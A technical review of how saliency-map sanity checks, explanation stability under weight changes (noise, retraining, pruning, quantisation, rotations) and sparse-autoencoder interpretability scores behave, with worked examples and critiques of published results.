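*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes an experiment that randomised only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. Maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, still had a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Trained features in the lower layers can justify some similarity, but hardly a perfect match, since random upper layers would combine those features differently.

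### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT avoids both the order of the layers and the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and asks whether the map has become more complex. The measure of complexity, $\xi$, is the entropy of a histogram. The scores of a map $e$ go into $B$ bins, and if a share $p_i$ of them falls into bin $i$, then

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^B p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if all scores fall into one bin and $\ln B$ if they spread evenly over all the bins. The test's result is the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the random network's map $\hat e$:

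$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here a high score is good. For example, take a map of 16 pixels and four bins:

| Map of | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trained network | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.822 |
| the random network | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1.255 |

The trained network's map has low scores for most pixels and high scores for a few, while the random network's map resembles noise. The result is $(1.255-0.822)/0.822$, or about 0.53.

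The new score removes the advantage of pure noise. Random maps are equally complex before and after randomisation, so their Efficient MPRT score is about 0. In the experiments by Hedström and colleagues, random maps ranked lower than under the original test, but not always last, because Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LRP's $\epsilon$-rule did slightly worse in some settings.

The ranking of the real methods also changed a lot. Guided Backpropagation, which *Sanity Checks* had rejected, now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on every task.

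### What a rise in entropy measures

Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's class probabilities are close to even, so a faithful explanation of it should contain less information. If a method involves no random sampling, a test score other than 0 proves that the weights affect its maps, but a score of 0 does not prove that they have no effect. A histogram shows how many pixels have each value but not where they are, so the test can still give a 0 when a map moves entirely from the bird to the sky, or when every pixel's value changes sign. In a linear model the gradient is the weights themselves, so shuffling them changes the model completely but leaves the entropy the same.

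The problem is clearest when an explanation map is constant. LIME and KernelSHAP explain an output by hiding regions of the image and recording how the output changes. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that both gave constant maps for a fully random ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on those regions. A constant map was therefore the correct explanation. The paper's similarity test sets the similarity to 0 in this case, so both methods pass. Efficient MPRT would give them −1, its lowest possible score, because a constant map has zero entropy.

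The score also depends on how noisy the original map was. Hedström and colleagues use 100 bins, which limits the entropy to 4.61. A method whose maps start at an entropy of 2 can score up to 1.30, but one whose maps start at 3.5 can score at most 0.32, however strongly it depends on the weights. Dividing by the original entropy therefore favours methods with concentrated maps, although Hedström and colleagues regard it as a way to make methods comparable.

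They also observe that no method reached the theoretical maximum, and conclude that all of them perform poorly in absolute terms. A map of normally distributed noise would not reach that maximum either. With equal-width bins from the lowest to the highest score, such a map with $224\times224$ pixels has an entropy of about 3.9, because most of its scores lie near the middle of the range.

The rise of Guided Backpropagation may have a similar explanation. Nie and colleagues proved that this method approximately recovers the input image from a random convolutional network with enough filters. Randomising the network would then change the map from a few selected patches to the whole picture, which probably spreads the scores over more bins. This would count as a success under Efficient MPRT, although the original test was meant to catch methods that copy the input. Hedström and colleagues did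 not examine this possibility. Comparing the random network's map directly with the input image would show whether this explanation is right.

A positive score shows some dependence on the weights, but its size mostly reflects how much more evenly the scores spread in a random network than in a trained one.

### Testing the tests

Hedström and colleagues compared the three tests using MetaQuantus, a framework that several of them had helped develop. It adds minor or disruptive noise to the images or the weights and then repeats the test. A good test's results should change little under minor noise and a lot under disruptive noise. The framework checks this for the distribution of the scores and for the ranking of the explanation methods. The meta-consistency score is the average of the four results, and a perfect score is 1.

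The researchers ran this on 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of explanation methods. Efficient MPRT was best in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. But the margins were small, and the averages over their published results differ between small and large networks:

| Test | Small networks (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) | VGG-16 and ResNet-18 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original MPRT | 0.600 | 0.623 |
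| Smooth MPRT | 0.614 | 0.635 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.668 | 0.625 |

On ImageNet, Efficient MPRT is practically no more reliable than the original MPRT. The difference is far smaller than the standard deviations of the individual results, which are mostly around 0.05. Because the framework needs a single number per image, the researchers used only the fully randomised network for the original test and Smooth MPRT. The comparison therefore does not show whether the bottom-up order makes a test more reliable.

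A test that always returned the same score would get about 0.5 on this scale, because it would be perfectly stable under minor noise but would never react to disruptive noise. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, found this pattern in satellite images. They compared explanations with land-use maps, and every explanation got the maximum score when one type of land filled the whole image. The two measures that make this comparison had average reliability scores of 0.51 and 0.52. The randomisation tests scored only slightly better, at 0.60 to 0.67.

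### The tests in current use

Klotz and colleagues used Efficient MPRT, which their tables call simply "MPRT", as one of ten measures for evaluating explanations of satellite images. Its reliability score was 0.68, among the highest of the ten. They applied it to five explanation methods and to random maps on three datasets:

| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
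| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random maps | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

By the formula, random maps should score about 0, so the published values are presumably rescaled, and only the order within each column matters. LIME never does better than random maps, and LRP and occlusion each do slightly worse than random maps on one dataset. LIME's coarse maps are a likely cause of its result. Klotz and colleagues divided each image into 15 regions, and every pixel in a region gets the same score, so the entropy depends mainly on the region sizes, which don't change when the weights do.

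They also tested whether the maps for two different classes differ. Random maps scored highest on all three datasets, at 0.96 to 0.98, as one would expect from the objection that similarity measures give noise high scores. Klotz and colleagues recommend randomisation measures for their reliability but warn that a reliable measure may not be valid.

The review *Unifying VXAI* sorts the evaluation measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. Of these publications, 119 proposed datasets with a known right answer, five proposed a version of the parameter randomisation test, and two proposed a test with randomised training data. These figures are counts of proposals, not of how often researchers use each test. The review notes that few of the measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

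Recent papers that introduce or compare explanation methods still mostly use their own variants of the original test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. Its masks for trained and fully random networks had a Pearson correlation of 0.278 over 100 images, and the paper presents this as a substantial change. Without a comparison between two random networks, it is unclear whether the remaining similarity comes from the image alone.

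Cedro and Chlebus re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers in each of their networks. Ten layers are more than half of an 18-layer network but only a fifteenth of a 152-layer one, so networks of different sizes are hard to compare. They also used the absolute value of the correlation, so a map with all its signs reversed counts as unchanged.

*LAYER* (2025), a study of medical images of patients with back pain, relies on a drop in the average size of the scores after re-initialisation. This is weak evidence, because smaller random weights can shrink the scores by themselves.

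Even "full" randomisation can leave some trained weights in place. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the vision transformer kept its trained query, key and value weights, which determine how much each patch attends to the others and what information it receives from them. It also kept its trained position vectors and normalisation layers. The remaining correlation of 0.454 for one form of LRP may therefore be partly due to what the network had learned.

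## Explanations under small and function-preserving weight changes

Researchers who run randomisation tests damage a network on purpose and want its explanations to change a lot. In everyday use, engineers change networks less drastically, by retraining them, fine-tuning them on new data or compressing them to fit on a phone, and users then expect the explanations to stay roughly the same. How much the explanations can acceptably change depends on how much the network's function has changed, which the size of the weight change predicts poorly.

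### First-order distortion

Let the explanation be the gradient of an output $f(x;w)$, and let the weights change from $w$ to $w+\eta$. If $\eta$ is small and switches no ReLU on or off, the score of input $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta E_i\approx\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial w_j}\,\eta_j$$

The mixed derivative in the sum is the rate at which weight $j$ changes the slope for input $i$. If the changes $\eta_j$ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average squared change of the whole map is about

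$$s^2\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial w_j}\Big)^2$$

The smallest possible ReLU network has one input, one hidden unit and no biases:

$$f(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$$

For positive $x$ and $w_1$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w_1w_2$. The mixed derivative is $w_2$ for the first weight and $w_1$ for the second. With $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0.5$, the gradient is 1. By the first-order formula, adding 0.1 to each weight should raise the gradient by about $0.5\times0.1+2\times0.1=0.25$. The new gradient is $2.1\times0.6=1.26$, so the actual increase is 0.26. The formula omits the product of the two weight changes, which accounts for the remaining 0.01.

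With $w_1=4$ and $w_2=0.25$, the network computes the same function for every input, but the same noise has a larger effect:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Gradient | After adding 0.1 to each weight | After raising each weight by 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.1025 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.435 | 1.1025 |

Distance in weight space is therefore a misleading measure of how much the gradient changes. The two sets of weights are about 2.02 apart but give the same gradient. Adding 0.1 to each weight moves either set by only 0.14, yet it changes the gradient by 26 or 43.5 per cent, depending on the starting set.

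The noise changes the function from $x$ to $1.26x$ in the first network and to $1.435x$ in the second. At $x=1$, the output and the gradient both rise by 0.26 in the first network and by 0.435 in the second, so the explanation tracks the function equally well in both. Researchers should compare the distortion in an explanation with the change in the function on the same inputs.

Making the noise proportional to each weight avoids the problem here, as the last column of the table shows. This works for any two ReLU networks that differ only by such a rescaling of their units, because the rescaling multiplies each weight by a constant, the noise multiplies it by a random factor, and the order of the two multiplications doesn't matter.

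A small change in the function can still cause a large change in the gradient. For $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$, moving $b$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output by at most 0.02 at any input, but the gradient at $x=1$ falls from 1 to 0. The first-order formula does not capture this jump because the ReLU has switched off. The Integrated Gradients score at $x=1$, with a baseline of zero, falls only from 0.01 to 0, because completeness requires it to equal the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

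### Limits for global feature effects

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derived limits on the distortion of explanations that describe a whole dataset instead of one input. They studied three curves, each of which shows how the output depends on a feature as its value $v$ varies:

- Partial dependence sets the feature to $v$ in every row of the data and averages the outputs.
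- Conditional dependence averages the outputs only over rows where the feature is already close to $v$.
- Accumulated local effects average the slope with respect to the feature among rows near each value, then add up these slopes from the feature's lowest value $v_{\min}$ to $v$.

If the network changes from $f$ to $f'$, partial dependence at any value changes by at most

$$\sup_x|f(x)-f'(x)|$$

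because an average difference cannot exceed the largest one. The same limit holds for conditional dependence, with the largest difference taken only over the inputs that can occur. Partial dependence needs the wider range because it creates unrealistic rows, for example a child with a pensioner's income. A change in the function at inputs nobody will ever see can therefore move the curve.

For accumulated local effects, the limit depends on the slopes:

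$$(v-v_{\min})\,\sup_x\Big|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}-\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x_s}\Big|$$

where $x_s$ is the feature. This limit can be very loose. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function of one feature changes its slope by up to 10, so over a range of length 1 the formula allows the curve to move by 10. The curve actually moves by at most 0.02, because adding up the slopes gives back the function.

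Baniecki and colleagues also tested pretrained three-layer networks, with original accuracies of 74 to 92 per cent, on six tabular datasets for tasks such as predicting income, credit risk and diabetes. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weights of one layer after another, starting from the output, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. In many cases accumulated local effects changed significantly less than the other two curves. They tracked accuracy after each layer and tried other noise levels, and the difference remained where the noise was strong enough to lower accuracy. They count this smaller change as a failure of the randomisation test.

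As with the convolutional layers discussed earlier, noise of this size would overwhelm trained weights of typical size. The verdict of failure is still questionable, because accumulated local effects depend only on slopes. If the noise mainly shifts all predictions up or down, partial dependence shifts with them, but accumulated local effects correctly do not change unless one adds back the average prediction, as is common. Subtracting each curve's average before the comparison would show whether the shapes also differ.

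Baniecki and colleagues say their result is consistent with *Sanity Checks*, which they read as showing that gradient-based explanations hardly respond to such changes. However, the plain gradient passed the test in *Sanity Checks*, meaning that it did change when the weights were randomised.

### Averaging over noisy weights

If small weight changes disturb a map, averaging over many of them should steady it. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, proposed this as a counterpart to SmoothGrad, with the noise in the weights instead of the input:

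$$E_{\text{NG}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M E(x;\,w\odot\eta_m),\qquad \eta_m\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)$$

Because the noise is proportional to each weight, NoiseGrad treats the networks with weights $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(4,\,0.25)$ alike.

To first order, the distortions from the $M$ noisy networks cancel on average. Bykov and colleagues found ten samples sufficient, which reduces the typical random error to about a third of that in a single noisy map. Averaging also smooths the jumps in the gradient where ReLUs switch. In the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$, if only $b$ receives noise, with $\sigma=0.2$, the average gradient at $x=1$ falls from 0.52 to 0.48 as $b$ moves from 0.99 to 1.01, whereas the plain gradient falls from 1 to 0.

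However, the trained network's slope at that point is 1, not 0.52. An average of gradients is the gradient of the average output, so NoiseGrad applied to the plain gradient explains the average output of the noisy networks. Someone looking for a fault in one particular network may want that network's own map.

The committee is also designed to behave differently from the original network. Bykov and colleagues set $\sigma$ so that accuracy falls about 5 per cent of the way from its original value to chance. A ten-class network with 86 per cent accuracy would fall to about 82 per cent. They want some of the noisy networks to have a decision boundary near the image because they expect the gradient to be more informative there. They also propose FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the input and the weights, each at half its usual level.

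They tested the methods on MNIST digits placed on random photographs, so the relevant region was known. The table gives averages over 256 images for a ResNet-9. Higher is better for every measure except sensitivity to small input changes, where lower is better.

| Method | Scores lie on the digit | Faithfulness | Sensitivity to input changes | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
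| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

SmoothGrad already provides most of the improvement in locating the digit. The gains in faithfulness are small compared with the standard deviation between images, which is about 0.15. NoiseGrad's clearest advantage is stability under small input changes, which is how the survey by Subhash and colleagues defines robustness. None of the four measures tests whether retraining or compressing the network changes the maps.

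### Rotating the hidden vectors of a language model

Many transformers allow a larger family of function-preserving changes than ReLU networks do. An engineer can apply the same rotation to all of a layer's hidden vectors and build the reverse rotation into the neighbouring weights. This changes every vector's coordinates but preserves the vectors' lengths, the angles between them and the model's output.

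This matters for explanations of text because a researcher has to combine the scores of a word's coordinates into one score. Rotating a word's gradient of $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$. The sum of the absolute scores rises from 1 to 1.41, but the Euclidean length remains 1. Gradient times input, summed over the coordinates, also stays the same because it is an inner product. Whether an explanation meets the requirement of zero distortion can therefore depend on how the researcher combines the coordinates.

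In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) measured how such rotations affect a different kind of analysis, which uses a language model's hidden vectors to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The analysis first counts the main directions, or components, along which the text's hidden vectors vary. It then scores how much of the answer's hidden vectors lies along these components and compares the score with a threshold to make the decision.

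To count components, the procedure shuffles the values of each coordinate among the tokens and keeps the components that have more variance than the shuffled data. Shuffling removes the covariance between coordinates on average and leaves the variance of each coordinate as it was. The result then depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose that all the variance lies along one direction. Before and after a rotation by 45 degrees, the covariance matrices are

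$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest variance along any direction is 1 in both cases. In the first case, the shuffled data also have a variance of 1 along that direction, so the count is 0. In the second case, the shuffled data have a variance of only about 0.5 in every direction if there are many tokens, so the count is 1.

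Karasan applied five transformations to each of five models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion weights: three Qwen models, SmolLM2 and Pythia. Using three collections of questions, he made 75 comparisons, each on 100 texts. He confirmed on ten prompts that the transformed models produced the same tokens as the originals and that the probabilities differed only by rounding errors.

In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79 per cent of the texts and the decision for 26 per cent. The count typically changed by only about 2 out of 39. Karasan chose the decision thresholds on the original models and did not adjust them afterwards, so recalibration might reverse some of the changed decisions. But it could not correct the order of the scores, which reversed between the text with the evidence and the text without it for a median of 10 per cent of the questions.

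Two controls support the proposed cause. When Karasan repeated the shuffling with new random numbers on four of the untransformed models, none of 1,200 decisions changed. He also removed a preprocessing step that scales all coordinates to the same variance, so that the rotation left the observed variances along the components unchanged. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

Two alternative scores, which use only inner products, changed by less than one ten-millionth under the transformations. They separated texts with evidence from texts without it about as well as the original score did, so the original score's dependence on coordinates had no visible benefit.

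### Retraining with another seed

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units. They trained 100 networks for each source, holding the other two fixed, and another 100 with all three varying. They used three tabular and two image datasets, and compared maps from the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP.

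The maps of two networks were compared only where the networks had similar overall performance and predicted the same class. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap between the highest-scored features. On images, the three sources of variation differed less in their effects. Changing the initial weights also often increased disagreement between the networks' predictions.

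In each pair whose maps were compared, the two networks therefore predicted the same label, but they did not necessarily compute the same function. One network can predict "seven" with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.99, and the two can respond differently to a change in the image. Part of the difference between their maps then correctly reflects a difference between the networks.

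Broad explanations survive retraining better than detailed ones. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined neural networks that plan delivery routes, with each type trained from four seeds. Explanation maps from two seeds agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. When the importance scores were grouped into families of features, the seeds agreed on the most important family in 95 to 99 per cent of cases for one type of network, and in about 63 per cent for the least stable ones. Many stops had similar scores, so a slight change could reorder them. If the retrained networks also chose different routes, some of the disagreement between their explanations is legitimate.

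With very little data, the initial weights can dominate the explanation. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient scores to select features in a study of heat stress in corals. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds selected feature sets that overlapped no more than random ones, with a stability of 0.00 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. With the same seed and slightly different training data, the stability was 0.13 to 0.30. The networks' performance also varied with the seed, so their predictions were not stable either. The paper contrasts these figures with a t-test, which selected identical features every time, but a t-test has no seed and always gives the same result on the same data.

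### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network, usually to change what it does, so its explanations should change as well. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) therefore subtracts the Integrated Gradients map of the original language model from that of the fine-tuned one. By completeness, the differences add up to

$$\big(f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(\bar x)\big)-\big(f_{\text{old}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(\bar x)\big)$$

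so they divide the change in the model's response among the words. In the paper's example, "headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but the score of "mild" had risen the most. Someone who looked only at the new map would have missed the word that best accounts for the change. The word "mild" came first with all three fine-tuning seeds. All three runs started from the same trained model, which may explain why they agreed better than networks trained from scratch, though this is a single example.

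*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks how explanations change during fine-tuning. After each pass through the training data, it calculates one minus the Spearman correlation between the new and previous word scores, averaged over a fixed set of texts. This average is the explanation distortion between two successive sets of weights. The predictions can also change, so a high value can simply mean that the model is still learning. A low value shows that the ranking of the words has settled, but this can also happen when the model relies on a misleading shortcut.

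Someone can also deliberately tune a network's weights to make its explanations misleading while maintaining its accuracy, as work surveyed by Mishra and colleagues shows.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) compares maps at several levels of pruning. For pictures of a church, a springer spaniel and a parachute, Integrated Gradients maps became clearer up to about 30 per cent pruning, and noisier at 50 to 70 per cent. Plain gradient maps remained mostly noisy. These are judgements by eye, and a clearer map is not necessarily more accurate. The maps also don't show whether the network's predictions stayed the same.

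Heavier pruning can make a map meaningless. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on medical images. Removing weights at random weakened the activations, while removing the smallest weights largely preserved them. Extreme pruning of either kind produced degenerate maps because the gradients that distinguish the classes collapsed. When the average gradients in Grad-CAM are close to zero, the map contains little except small irregularities, which the software scales up to full brightness.

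The paper concludes that a compressed network can predict well without giving reliable explanations. But the collapse is a change in the function. If the class scores hardly respond to the activations any more, an almost empty Grad-CAM map is correct, and the problem is in the pruned network. SNIP, a pruning method that keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, preserved the explanations better.

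### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight slightly so that it can be stored in fewer bits. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the weights of five convolutional networks to 8 and 4 bits without retraining. The networks distinguished pizza from steak, or motorbikes from bicycles. Accuracy fell only marginally. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the maps before and after rounding.

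| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the most important fifth of the pixels in the LIME maps had an overlap of 0.143 (shared area divided by combined area). Two random selections of that size would score about 0.11, so hardly any agreement remained.

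Rabbi and colleagues conclude that a network can keep its accuracy and still change how it reaches its decisions. However, accuracy depends only on the predicted labels. For one of their images, EfficientNet-B0 predicted the same label after rounding to 8 bits, but its confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539. That is a large change in the function, so a faithful explanation might have had to change too.

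LIME also adds variation because it chooses at random which regions to hide. Mishra and colleagues cite several studies that found its explanations uncertain for reasons like this. Comparing two LIME runs on the same unrounded network would show how much of the low similarity comes from LIME itself. Some evidence suggests that LIME's maps for MobileNetV2 were weak even before rounding. Rabbi and colleagues measured how much more confident a network was when they added the highest-scored regions first than when they removed them first. Before rounding, this gap for LIME was only 0.056 on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.425 on VGG19.

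They report that these gaps mostly changed little after rounding, so the new maps fitted the rounded networks roughly as well as the old maps had fitted the originals. For VGG19 with LIME, however, the gap fell to 0.336 at 4 bits.

They also looked separately at images that a network classified correctly before rounding and wrongly afterwards. For these images, the average correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps was negative for every network, ranging from -0.63 to -0.05 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues infer that the rounded networks relied on different parts of the image. But the maps may differ simply because they explain different classes. With two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, and Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part. If each map explained the class its own network predicted, the two maps would highlight opposite regions even if both networks used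 the image in nearly the same way. Computing both maps for the same class would show whether this is the reason.

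## Trained and random language models compared through sparse autoencoders

Attribution maps score the parts of an input, but many researchers who study language models want to know what the activations inside the network represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. If these units reflect what a language model has learned, they should look different in a model that has learned nothing, so a language model with random weights can serve as a control.

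### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model turns each token into a vector, and each of its layers adds something to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector $x$ at one layer and, in the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, computes

$$z=f(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W^{\text{dec}}z+b^{\text{dec}}$$

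The encoder produces the activations $z$ of the units, and the function $f$, for example a ReLU, sets most of them to zero. There are usually 16 to 64 times as many units as entries in $x$. Each unit has its own decoder vector, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

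The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activation, so the autoencoder learns to use few units at a time. TopK autoencoders drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. JumpReLU autoencoders learn thresholds below which units stay off.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis, under which a network represents features as directions in its activation space and stores more of them than the space has dimensions, with only a few active at once. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the network's activations accurately using few units. Researchers hope that its decoder vectors will match the network's own features, but the loss does not require this.

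### Describing and scoring the units

Dictionaries can contain more than 100,000 units, too many for people to label, so a language model describes each unit based on texts that strongly activate it. A judge, also a language model, then uses each description to predict where the unit is active in other texts. The auto-interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million units of GPT-2 this way would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

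In the "detection" task, the judge decides whether a text activates the unit. In the "fuzzing" task, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the unit. The score a useless description gets depends on the task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the judge 14 texts per unit, ten of them random, so a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

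### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Their paper is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

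| Version | What is random | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All the weights | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All the weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back | The same, plus the trained token vectors |
| Step 0 | All the weights | The architecture and the model's actual starting values |
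| Control | The input vector of each token, with a new draw at every occurrence | All the other trained weights |

The three random models still give a token the same input vector wherever it occurs, but the control does not, so its trained layers cannot recognise any word.

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many units as input dimensions and 32 units active at a time. They scored 100 units per autoencoder on the fuzzing task using AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions differed more in the smaller models.

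The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on most reconstruction measures. One common measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It is unusable here because a random model predicts badly either way.

The main result held with ten times as much training data and with other dictionary sizes. On the 1-billion-weight model, autoencoders with only four active units and a very small dictionary reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score does detect some failures. When Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder on only one million tokens, its scores fell sharply in the later layers.

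### A describable unit without any learning

Token statistics alone can produce a unit that is easy to describe. Suppose a random model gives every token a random vector of length 1 with 512 entries. The cosine similarity between two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. Take a unit whose encoder weights are 1.8 times the vector for "trainers" and whose bias is $-0.9$. Its activation on "trainers" is $1.8-0.9=0.9$. Another token would activate it only if its cosine similarity with "trainers" were above 0.5, which is 11 standard deviations above the average. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens will contain practically no such tokens.

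Training rewards this unit. If no unit responds to "trainers", each occurrence of the word adds a squared error of 1 to the loss. If the unit's decoder vector equals the token's vector and its activation is $a$, each occurrence costs

$$(1-a)^2+\lambda a$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss is lowest at $a=0.9$, where it is 0.19. The unit reduces the loss by 0.81 every time the word occurs, so representing the most frequent tokens reduces the total loss most.

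The pattern survives random layers further up. If those layers add information from other words as a combined vector of length 0.5 in a random direction, the unit's activation typically changes by only $1.8\times0.5\times0.044$, or about 0.04. The description "the word *trainers*" still predicts the unit's activation almost perfectly. In the control, "trainers" has a different vector each time, so no unit can respond to it consistently.

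Heap and colleagues found a unit of this kind in the largest Pythia model before training. It responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics sports shoes. Its automatic description began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", which sounds like a concept, but the unit responded just as strongly to the shoes. A unit in a re-randomised model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its description was about people or entities with authority.

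Heap and colleagues suggest two causes for the similar scores. The first is that text is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any one passage, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If the input is $x=Dz$ with sparse features $z$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same features but with different directions.

The second possibility is that random layers make activations sparser, whatever the input. A test of this used artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed the data through a random two-layer network. Before the network, autoencoders could reconstruct the data with far fewer active units than they needed for Gaussian noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, because the network had made the noise easier to reconstruct as well.

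The researchers do not settle which cause matters more. Extra sparsity can improve the reconstruction of a random model's activations, but sparsity alone cannot make the units describable. A description has to link a unit to the text, and descriptions fail for the control, which breaks that link.

### How many tokens a unit responds to

To capture what the average score misses, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation spreads across different tokens. They took the texts that activate the unit most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The measure is the entropy

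$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

The "trainers" unit has an entropy of 0. A unit that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random models, where it was usually lower. The control had consistently high entropy because its units responded to arbitrary tokens, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. In the random models, units with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions, but the trained 6.9-billion-weight model also had units with both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score. Counting these units would separate the models better than averaging all the scores.

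The measure can also miss learned features. A unit that responded to "trainers" only when the word meant shoes would have an entropy of 0, but it would have to use context to distinguish the word's meanings, which a random model is unlikely to do so neatly. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

### Replies from defenders

The first version of the paper prompted comparisons with a study in which a brain scanner appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. In the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people who work on interpretability accepted the results but thought they revealed a problem with the scores, not with sparse autoencoders. One argued that autoencoders on random models still find single-token units, which are the easiest to describe, and said that all the random-model examples he had looked at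 in the appendix were single-token units. The entropy results support this explanation.

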